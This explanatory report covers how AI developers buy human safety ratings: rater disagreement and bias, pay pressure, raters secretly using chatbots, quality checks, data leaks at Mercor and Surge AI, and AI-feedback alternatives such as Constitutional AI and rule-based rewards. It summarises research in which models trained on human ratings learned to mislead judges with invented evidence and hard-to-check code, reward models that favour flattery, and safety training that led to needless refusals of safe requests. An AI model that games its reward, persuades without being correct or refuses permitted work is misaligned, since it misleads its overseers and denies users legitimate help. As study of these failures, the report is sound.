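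It is still unclear how much of the disagreement is noise, but having people score the same items twice would be a fairly direct way to find out. If one person's two scores for an item differ, on average, by as much as two people's scores do, the disagreement may be entirely noise. If two people's scores differ by more than that, the extra reflects something stable about them, either their values or how they read the guidelines. PluriHarms has no exact repeats and PRISM has few, so neither dataset is enough to answer the question. The success of personal predictions in PluriHarms suggests that at least some of the disagreement is stable. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated sincere differences from error either.

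Buyers could cheaply check whether raters are consistent by having them rate some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Screening applicants is unlikely to replace this check, because raters' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

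The reason raters disagree affects what a developer should buy. If the disagreement is noise, the developer needs better checks or clearer guidelines. If raters sincerely disagree, quality control won't make them agree, and the developer needs more raters from more backgrounds.

### What raters' biases do to a model

Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out, but the biases they share do not. One shared bias is favoring text that sounds confident. Hosking and colleagues had several models write in either an assertive or a cautious style, then compared the number of errors raters found with the number the researchers found themselves. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive text than in cautious text. They also gave more assertive responses higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers found an early sign that training on human preferences passes this bias on to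 models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large set of human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. That comparison covered only a handful of models from 2023.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made ordinary answers longer, more flattering, vaguer, heavier in jargon or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of original and altered answers. On average, the raters slightly preferred the originals, with a correlation of −0.12 between the features and their choices, but they picked the more flattering answer about half the time.

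Reward models trained on human preferences leaned clearly the other way, with a correlation of +0.36, probably because of their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Many of those answers may well have been better organized. But a reward model can't distinguish a preference for the list from a preference for the thinking behind it, so it may learn to reward lists, and training a language model against it would then encourage lists everywhere.

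The researchers partly corrected this by adding training pairs in which the padded or flattering answer lost. The reward models had contradicted the majority of raters on 39.4% of the test pairs, and this fell to 32.5%. A developer can therefore buy careful ratings and still end up with a model that has exaggerated the raters' tastes. (AI judges have biases of their own.)

The most worrying possibility is that training on ratings makes a model better at convincing people without making it more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for this claim. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

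People approved the models' work more often after training, but it was hardly more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, and by 18 percentage points for programs. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote code that passed simple tests but was harder to read.

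In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story to about a tenth of its typical length. In roughly 87% of cases, this left the story model too little text to determine the correct answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. Wen's team regards the reward model's limited information as part of the design, because real raters often can't check a long source either.

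Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward went up. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model, so their result weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it.

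Together, the two experiments suggest that a model learns to persuade when neither it nor its judge has the information needed to answer correctly. Some safety raters work in similar conditions. A rater with four minutes and no medical reference can judge whether a response about painkillers sounds responsible, but not whether the dose it gives is safe.

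## What can go wrong when rating is outsourced

A developer that outsources rating usually can't tell from the labels it gets back whether a rater read both responses, asked a chatbot which was better, or clicked at random. A wrong preference label is harder to notice than a bad translation because it is only a B where there should have been an A.

The provider can see more of the work, but it often has an incentive to finish it quickly. Developers commonly pay an agreed price per task or project, and the provider pays its experts and staff out of that, according to the Chinese business article *AI 数据公司凶猛* (roughly, "AI data companies are ferocious"; Huxiu, 2026). At a fixed price, the provider makes more profit when a task takes less time. Under an hourly contract, it gains from selling more hours, even if the labels don't improve.

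### How pay affects the ratings

The invented household chemicals job has 5,000 comparisons, with three raters for each. If the provider pays $1 a rating, a rater who spends four minutes on each one earns $15 an hour, and a rater who skims each one in two minutes earns $30.

Suppose skimming cuts a rater's accuracy from 90% to 75%. The rater still has about a 69% chance of passing the provider's test by getting at least 11 of the 15 known answers right. If everyone skims, the majority vote is wrong on about 780 comparisons instead of 140. The senior reviewer has to settle about 2,800 disagreements instead of 1,350, which gives the reviewer a reason to hurry too. All three raters are wrong on about 78 comparisons instead of 5, and the reviewer never sees these because the raters agree.

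Raters also learn what their reviewers like. If a reviewer keeps overturning "safe" labels on responses that name a dangerous chemical, the easiest way for raters to keep their jobs is to mark all such responses unsafe without reading them.

Some providers may score raters by how often they agree with others, which gives them a reason to copy the majority. A rater who thinks response A is safer but expects 70% of the other raters to pick B would expect a 30% chance of matching another rater by answering honestly and a 70% chance by picking B. Raters can do this without seeing each other's labels if they guess well. If they all do it, the provider sees almost perfect agreement, and the developer never learns that three in ten raters thought A was safer.

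Hourly pay doesn't remove the pressure if each task has a time limit. Ifeng's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data, many of them for Mercor. Nearly all the interviewees described projects where demands grew while time limits and pay shrank. On one project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers dropped whatever they were doing and raced each other until a progress bar showed no tasks were left.

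One of them, a former television writer whom the article calls Chris, was timed to the second by software called Insightful. He switched it off while reading the instructions so he would look faster. When he went over a time limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task unpaid. If managers use records like his to set the next limit, it will be too short for anyone who reads the instructions with the timer running.

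The article is good evidence that such pressure exists, but it can't show how common the pressure is in safety rating. These workers mostly wrote rubrics, model answers and difficult office tasks, and people who agree to talk to a reporter may be unhappier than most.

### Raters who use chatbots

Workers hired to write text may be tempted to have a chatbot do it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the summaries they submitted. They based the estimate on the workers' keystrokes and on a classifier trained to distinguish summaries known to be written by people from ones written by a model.

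The same group tried to prevent this in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). When the researchers gave no instructions about chatbots, about 30% of workers' summaries involved one. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half. The chatbot summaries were good but resembled each other. Workers who were free to use chatbots also included more of the essential keywords than those who were asked not to.

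For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin posted the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a participant panel, in the summer of 2025. About 50 people answered on each. The researchers flagged anyone who admitted using a chatbot, pasted something into every open question, or both copied survey text and pasted in a fairly long passage from elsewhere. They flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

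The researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and some people on Mechanical Turk may have said yes without reading the question. But the gap is far too large for a few such mistakes to explain.

On Prolific, none of the 50 people whom the researchers asked not to use AI appeared to have used it, but only four people appeared to have used it in the group they didn't ask. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of people may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

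Survey respondents who earn $1.25 for five minutes are a poor guide to how many professional safety raters use chatbots, because raters on a managed project usually go through more screening and have more to lose. But a safety rater who only has to pick A or B is harder to catch. Xu and Malkin mostly relied on pasted text to detect chatbot use, and this rater can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and click. Written reasons, rubrics and red-teaming attacks leave more evidence.

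A rater's written explanation can also be misleading. Suspected chatbot users got a simple multiple-choice comprehension question right only 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else, even though the leading chatbots could answer it. Xu and Malkin think some people let a chatbot write the long answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention. A rater who did the same would submit a careless label with a well-written reason.

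Three raters who consult the same chatbot are likely to share its mistakes. A developer that bought human labels to test its AI judge could end up testing one model against another.

Providers strictly forbid raters to use AI, but tight deadlines give raters a reason to use it anyway. One retail expert in the Ifeng feature had to write requests that a model would fail to carry out properly. After the time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written. Red-teaming clients pay for people to come up with such requests themselves.

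### Who did the work, and how much of it is junk

A developer may also be wrong about who its raters are. In Xu and Malkin's experiment, 40.8% of participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. They could have been a coordinated group, or a few people with many accounts. If one person casts three votes from different accounts, the developer learns no more than it would from one vote.

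A provider's own staff can cause a similar problem. According to Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, Mercor accused an early employee of embezzlement. He was running a project for Anthropic and had paid his father and brother hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. A former colleague told the outlet that the project needed doctoral-level expertise in computer science, and that the employee had his father do most of the work because he knew no other expert. Mercor fired the employee, who declined to comment. The company said its founders hadn't known about the payments, but the former colleague said many early employees had.

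If the colleague is right, a customer that expected a range of experts got mainly the father's work. He may have been well qualified, and nothing suggests the project concerned safety.

There is less public evidence about spam on large projects. Employees of data companies told the Ifeng reporter that they constantly struggle to filter out AI-generated junk. Huxiu cites industry reports that experts have put their names to synthetic data, and that AI developers have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data in disorder. Neither article reports how often this happens, and much of the data was for training models to do office work.

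Academic buyers have been a little more open. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen chatbot-written ones. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed such answers. Most of the 44 based their judgment on an AI-like writing style. More than a third had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers.

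An answer's style is weak grounds for refusing to pay the person who wrote it. When two people judged the answers in Xu and Malkin's study by eye, they suspected 6 participants whom the researchers hadn't flagged on other evidence, and cleared 11 whom the researchers had flagged.

### What quality checks catch and miss

Providers have several ways to catch bad work, and each has gaps.

| Check | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
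|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Mix in items that the developer has already labeled | Guessing and failure to read | Poor judgment on harder items |
| Repeated items | Show a rater the same item again later | Random clicking | A steady misreading, or a chatbot that answers the same way twice |
| Second review | Have an experienced person recheck some labels | Mistakes on which raters disagree | Mistakes that raters and reviewer share |
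| Activity monitoring | Log time, typing and open programs | Idle time and pasted text | A chatbot on another device |
| Trust scores | Turn a rater's record into a number that decides who gets work | People with a history of bad work | A trusted rater who starts cutting corners |

Known answers work well when the guidelines have settled the matter. In the chemicals example, the developer had decided that warnings from product labels were safe, so a rater who kept marking them unsafe was making a mistake. But if the question is whether a joke is insulting, the "known" answer is just the opinion of whoever wrote it.

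In DICES, the chatbot safety dataset described earlier, experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations. Suppose a provider drew 15 of those conversations at random, used the experts' labels as the answer key and set a pass mark of 11. A conscientious rater who always sided with the majority would match the experts 66% of the time and have only about a 38% chance of passing. The provider would be getting rid of people for having ordinary opinions. The remaining raters would agree with the experts more often, so the data would look better. (An everyday batch would contain fewer provocative conversations than DICES, so the problem would probably be smaller.)

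A provider can avoid this by testing raters only on clear cases. The developer then learns that a rater who passes was paying attention, but still knows little about how they handle borderline cases, which are the main reason to ask a person. Raters may also learn to recognize the easy items and concentrate on those.

Answer keys can be wrong even when a question has a right answer. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems for testing models. Huxiu reports that a check of 138 of the problems found substantive faults in 59.4%.

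Data companies told the Ifeng reporter that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and stop raters from using AI. One such program, Insightful, tracks everything a worker does on the computer and, if they type nothing for a few minutes, displays a message to check whether they have been working. The company may dock pay for time that the software classes as unproductive. But a safety rater may need a few minutes without typing to read two long answers properly. The software also did not stop Chris or the retail expert, who turned it off.

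Speed is a poor sign of chatbot use as well. In Xu and Malkin's experiment, suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with six for everyone else. A question about the shape of a red ball was more promising. Most suspected chatbot users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said "round" or "a circle". The question will probably stop working once people know about it.

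Everyone in the experiment, on both platforms, had an approval rate above 98% from earlier customers, yet suspected chatbot use was 8% on one platform and 84% on the other. A high approval rate may only mean that past customers didn't look closely.

A developer can also test a dataset by training one model with it and one without, then comparing the two. Huxiu reports that AI developers have begun to do this before deciding what to buy. The comparison can expose a useless batch even if every label looks plausible. For safety ratings, though, it is only as reliable as the developer's safety test, and a bad label on a rare kind of request might make no visible difference. Someone could also mislabel items deliberately to change how a model behaves, and checks designed to find careless raters might miss a person who labels most items correctly.

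### Leaked instructions and stolen data

Outsourcing puts a developer's plans on other companies' computers. In 2025 Business Insider found that Surge AI had left its list of websites for raters working on Claude in an open Google Drive folder. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the list had more than 120 approved sites and more than 50 banned ones, including Stanford University's and The Wall Street Journal's. Surge AI took the list offline after Business Insider asked about it.

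A list of websites isn't much help to an attacker. Surge AI also left safety guidelines open to anyone with the link, and these could be more useful, because someone who knows a chatbot's limits can word a request to stay just inside them. A leaked set of successful red-teaming attacks would be even worse if the developer hadn't yet fixed the failures.

The 2026 breach at Mercor was far larger. On March 27, hackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI services. These versions were available for about 40 minutes and copied passwords and access keys from systems that installed them. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on April 2 that Mercor had confirmed a breach that might have exposed company and user data.

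The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) draws on court filings and the hackers' own claims, which put the stolen data at about four terabytes. Roughly three terabytes of this was recorded video interviews and identity documents. The rest included 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. The names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers may have been taken.

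Mercor (2026) published findings on June 25, after an investigation with outside specialists. It said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, that it had no evidence of fraud, and that it was offering those people identity protection. Mercor didn't give a number, but 40,000 people would be less than 1% of five million, so the two accounts could both be true.

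It is less clear whether the hackers learned how Mercor's clients train their models. The Next Web, following a report in Wired, wrote that the breach may have exposed labeling instructions and methods for choosing data. Mercor said the effect on customers' information was very limited because many of them use their own platforms for the work. That explanation is plausible, and it is a good reason for developers to run their own rating software. But no public evidence settles whether the hackers learned how clients train their models or whether any safety data was involved.

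Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Meta has since ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. In its June statement, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

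Investors don't seem to have been put off. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July the company was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Mercor faces at least seven class actions. Some of the plaintiffs say it monitored contractors, shared their data with clients and used recordings of their job interviews to train AI without telling them clearly enough. Mercor denies the allegations, calls them speculative and says it follows the law.

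### Working conditions

Pay for this work varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A Mercor project for Meta called Musen paid $21 an hour and employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Managers had been telling workers how happy the client was, according to one account quoted in Futurism's *Short Changed*.

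On November 11, 2025, Mercor told the workers that the Musen project was ending because of "project scope changes" (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). It then offered them places on a very similar project at $16 an hour, about 24% less. Mercor said in the offer email that the new project would have steadier work and let people work more hours.

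A sudden cancellation hurts the people who were counting on the money. One worker in the Ifeng feature lost her first Mercor project within days of starting, while she was saving for a deposit on an apartment. It can also hurt the ratings, because when experienced raters leave, their replacements have to learn the developer's rules from scratch. The same woman accepted her next job on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the training session, and then worked until she had to sleep. She had to judge conversations between chatbots and users, including whether the chatbot's tone was suitable.

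Mercor's workers often know the customer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues if they find out who it is. A rater who doesn't know whether a chatbot is for children or doctors will find it harder to judge which answers are safe. Raters who don't know which developer they are working for also can't easily hold it to a promise of fair pay, such as the one in Anthropic's system cards.

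Some safety work also requires people to read violent, sexual or hateful material all day. The best-documented harm is among content moderators, who decide what to remove from social media. Sama, an outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, reviewed some of the most graphic posts on Facebook and Instagram for Meta from 2019 until 2023. It stopped after lawsuits and allegations of poor conditions, psychological harm and union busting. Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, reported that a case brought by 184 former moderators was still before a Kenyan court in 2026.

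Moderators see real images and videos, often in large numbers, so their experience may be worse than that of most safety raters. But a rater comparing two answers to a request for child abuse material still has to read both. Repeated exposure might also affect the ratings by making some raters less sensitive to harm and others more sensitive.

After giving up moderation, Sama concentrated on labeling data for AI. In April 2026 Meta ended that contract too, and Sama announced more than 1,100 layoffs. It promised the workers counseling and help finding other work, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. By November the company was selling its assets and closing. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors. Losing Meta's business probably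 contributed too. The former moderators may now find it harder to collect any money from Sama if they win in court.

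## AI feedback in place of human ratings

A developer can avoid many of the problems of outsourced rating by training on AI feedback, meaning ratings produced by a model, instead of human ratings. The model, called an AI judge, follows written instructions much as a human rater does. In the household chemicals example, the developer would give the judge the two pages of rules, a question about bleach and two answers, and the judge would output "A" or "B". The developer would not have to recruit raters for the 5,000 comparisons, and the judge could label them all within hours.

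In RLHF, a reward model already does most of the scoring, and people supply only the labels it learns from. The simplest kind of AI feedback replaces those labels and changes nothing else. Even the guidelines can stay nearly the same. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, gave AI judges the guidelines its human raters used, minus some sentences about using language models and searching the web, along with up to eight labeled comparisons as examples.

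### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers replaced human labels for harm with 16 short principles, the "constitution". One told the judge to pick the answer that sounded more like someone wise, polite and ethical. The researchers began with a model that they had trained on human ratings to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. In the first stage, this model corrected its own answers:

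1. The researchers gave it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The model recommended an app.
2. They told it to identify anything harmful in its answer. It wrote that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal.
3. They told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful parts. The new version advised against hacking.
4. They repeated the critique and the rewrite until they had four revisions, picking a principle at random each time.

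The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Some critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally better. The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers.

In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt, and a judge picked the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained the reward model on the probability the judge gave each answer, not just its choice. A comparison might be recorded as 70% for A and 30% for B, which shows that the answers were fairly close, as a split vote among human raters would. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

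The reward model learned from 182,831 AI-generated comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF. Raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness, and it almost never gave evasive answers.

The test was a little unfair to human labels, though. The raters who compared the finished models had instructions to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, but those who had labeled the older training data did not. New human labels might have closed some of the gap. After too much training, the AI-trained model also developed a habit of telling people who sent it hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

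### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI project, instead breaks a detailed policy into propositions, which are small statements that are either true or false. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it refuses, that it criticizes the user, and that it provides at least part of what the user asked for.

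The judge estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. A simple formula combines these estimates with the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total score = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the weights are +2 for refusing, −1 for criticizing the user and −2 for complying. With invented scores, three possible responses might compare like this:

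| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Criticizes | Complies | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Polite refusal | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Working malware | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.35 |

The helpfulness score alone would have put the malware first. With the rules added, the polite refusal wins.

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They had requested each kind, so they knew the correct ranking without asking a rater. The fitting process penalizes any pair in which the better answer scores less than 1 point above the other. In the example, the polite refusal scores only 0.65 above the scolding one, so fitting would probably increase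 the penalty for criticizing the user.

The safety rules required just 518 answers labeled by hand, and the researchers labeled these themselves while tuning the judge's instructions. For comparison, they trained another model with ratings from experienced raters, who scored four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. The researchers then checked the finished models by hand, without knowing which model had written which answer:

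| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, on which the model trained with rules gets 97.1 and the model trained on human ratings gets 91.7. But a model without any safety training gets 95.8, because the score counts a needless refusal as heavily as a dangerous answer. A developer worried about bioweapons might reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 0.2% of its answers contained unsafe content, compared with about 4% for the rule-trained model. Those two figures come from the rule-based judge, but the human-trained model also did better on two other automatic checks.

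The human-trained model's caution was partly the developer's fault. The model's first version refused every safe request in the test. The researchers had asked raters to collect varied answers to each prompt, but hadn't told them how often to include a needless refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a bad example of any kind, too few to teach the model that refusing them was wrong. The researchers noticed the problem only after training a whole model, and fixed it by inserting refusals by hand. They point out that collecting human labels again is slow. By contrast, a developer can rewrite a badly worded proposition, and the change applies to every answer at once.

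### Training a model to reason from the policy

Under both methods, the finished model never sees the rules and has to infer them from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way of teaching a model the text of a safety policy so that it can recall the relevant part and reason about it before answering. The steps are:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
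2. Show it a safety prompt along with the relevant policy, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer.
3. Have an AI judge that can see the policy filter out poor examples.
4. Delete the policy from the remaining examples and train the model on them, so that it learns to produce the same reasoning from memory.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to score answers.

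In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site. The request is in a simple code, and the user tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes it silently, recalls that the policy forbids helping people evade the police, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1, the model it trained this way, resisted attacks better and refused needlessly less often than GPT-4o and two competitors' models. That is encouraging, but o1 was also a better reasoner than GPT-4o, so the comparison can't separate the effects of safety training and general ability. The quality of the model that writes the examples also matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses strong models to teach weaker ones and reports that the larger teachers wrote safer examples.

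| Method | Human work that disappears | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Comparing answers for harm | Writing principles and some of the provocative prompts, comparing answers for helpfulness, testing the finished model |
| Rule-based rewards | Rating answers to safety prompts in bulk | Writing the policy and propositions, labeling a few hundred answers, rating helpfulness, testing |
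| Policy-reasoning training | Writing or labeling example answers and reasoning | Writing the policy, plus any human work that goes into making the model helpful first |

A developer's own staff can do much of the remaining safety work, such as writing policies and labeling 518 answers. Helpfulness ratings, provocative prompts and tests are easier to buy from a provider. In the 2022 Anthropic experiment, Surge AI's raters compared the finished models.

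### The same training with human and AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, keeping the training method the same and changing the source of the labels. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and staying harmless in conversations where users often ask for something dangerous. OpenAI had already published human labels for the summaries, and Anthropic for the conversations. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2, and had people judge the results.

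| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answer rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

People who compared the two trained models directly had no meaningful preference, choosing the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have impressed the evaluators. After a correction for length, their summaries beat the starting model's only 59% and 61% of the time, but the two sources of labels still performed about equally. The corrected harmlessness rates were 91% and 78%.

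The judge didn't need to be much more capable than the model it was training. When the researchers used a small judge, the same size as the model being trained, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. That figure rose to 74% when they skipped the reward model and had the small judge score each summary from 1 to 10 during training. On the helpfulness task, the judge and the starting model were the same model, yet training still improved it, with a win rate of 66%.

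The harmlessness result is the most relevant to safety ratings and the hardest to interpret. Evaluators marked each answer only as harmless or harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The human labels also came from an early Anthropic project in which researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time. The 12-point lead may therefore reflect those labels as much as human raters in general. Still, a developer choosing between that dataset and an AI judge would have done better with the judge.

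### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. For the AI label they used GPT-4's prices at the time, although PaLM 2 had done the labeling. Each comparison took about 830 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 61 of output. The judge saw each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped:

2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) ≈ $0.06

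The estimate for a human label uses the price of Google's own labeling service, about $0.11 for every 50 words. At that rate, labeling a post and two summaries, 304 words in total, costs about $0.67, nearly 12 times as much as the AI label.

The gap has grown since then. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than $0.01. At those prices, the 15,000 human ratings in the household chemicals job would cost at least $15,000. An AI judge could label all 5,000 comparisons twice for under $100.

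These figures leave out some costs of both human and AI feedback. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that theirs exclude training raters, hiring experts instead of ordinary raters, and setting up the AI judge. Experts can cost more than $10 a label. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, researchers recruited experts through Surge AI at $250 an hour. If an expert took four minutes to make a safety comparison, one label would cost about $17, and labels from three experts would cost $50.

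Lambert's figure for AI feedback uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as its example. A newer judge that reasons at length might cost more per label. At $10 per million tokens, 2,000 tokens of reasoning alone would cost two cents. The developer also has to pay people to write the judge's instructions and check its work, although human raters need guidelines and checks too. Mu and colleagues, for example, had to audit a sample of their raters' labels every week.

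The largest omission is the cost of a wrong label. An AI judge that misreads the bleach rule could mislabel every comparison involving bleach. Those labels might cost only a few dollars, but the developer could spend much more training a model on them before noticing the error.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

A developer can split the labeling through routing, in which an AI judge labels the easy comparisons and people label the rest. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of 4,000 easy comparisons in the chemicals job but only 60% of 1,000 hard ones. If it labels them all, it makes 200 mistakes on the easy ones and 400 on the hard ones, for a total of 600. If the developer instead sends the hard ones to three raters who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is wrong on about 104, and the total falls to about 304. The developer pays for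 a fifth of the human labels it would need if the raters labeled every comparison.

This works only if the developer can tell which comparisons are hard. If it picked 1,000 at random, about 520 mistakes would remain, even if the raters were right 90% of the time on the easy ones.

Researchers have tried several ways of choosing which comparisons people should label. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda, Wang and colleagues, describes a router that sends each comparison to either a person or a model, and reports better labels as a result. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model labels everything first, and a reward model is trained on those labels. If the reward model's scores strongly contradict a label it was trained on, that label doesn't fit the pattern of the others and may be a mistake. People check these labels, and the process repeats. The paper reports that this matches the quality of fully human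 labels with less than half the human effort.

But if the AI judge makes the same mistake every time, the reward model learns the mistake as part of the pattern. None of the wrong labels then look suspicious, so no person sees them. Sending people a small random sample of labels, as well as the suspicious ones, would be a sensible precaution.

Experiments that combine human and AI feedback without routing have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both kinds of label. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained on human labels alone. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

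Mu and colleagues found a gain from adding their rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, which had caused many needless refusals. In tests on a medium-sized model, the share of safe requests that it answered rose from 75% to 92%, while the share of answers without forbidden content fell from 99% to 96%. (The appendix's two column headings seem to be swapped, since the figures as labelled would contradict the main text.) However, the rules did about as well without the human safety ratings, scoring 94% and 95% on the same measures. The experiment shows that AI feedback can make up for flawed human ratings, but those ratings added little to the rules.

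### How closely AI judges match people

The case for AI feedback on safety depends on AI judges getting safety questions right. Lambert wrote in 2026 that researchers hadn't fully established in which areas, including safety, AI feedback does better than human data.

Lee and colleagues' judge matched the human harmlessness labels at most 72% of the time, but those labels were noisy, so even a perfect judge would have disagreed with many of them. Mu and colleagues used a better standard, answers that OpenAI's researchers had labeled themselves. Their largest judge judged 94% of the propositions correctly, while the smallest managed only 44%, which is worse than chance. Narrow questions such as "does this contain an apology?" are also easier than deciding which of two answers is safer.

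The accuracy of automatic labels varies with the type of request. Mu and colleagues compared automatic and human labels for how a model should respond to each prompt. People agreed with 96% of the automatic labels that called for a gentle refusal, which the policy reserved for users who wanted to harm themselves. They agreed with 90% of the labels that called for a flat refusal, as for hate speech or criminal advice, and 85% of the labels that allowed an answer. Many prompts in the last group were deliberately borderline, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence. Automatic labels therefore seem least reliable on safe requests that look dangerous.

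Another test, *RMB* (2024), used students as raters. The students agreed on 86% of harmlessness comparisons and 70% of helpfulness comparisons. Where all three students agreed, AI judges matched them on 76% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the method. Excluding disputed comparisons removed many of the hard ones, so the AI judges' match rates are probably higher than a developer would see in practice.

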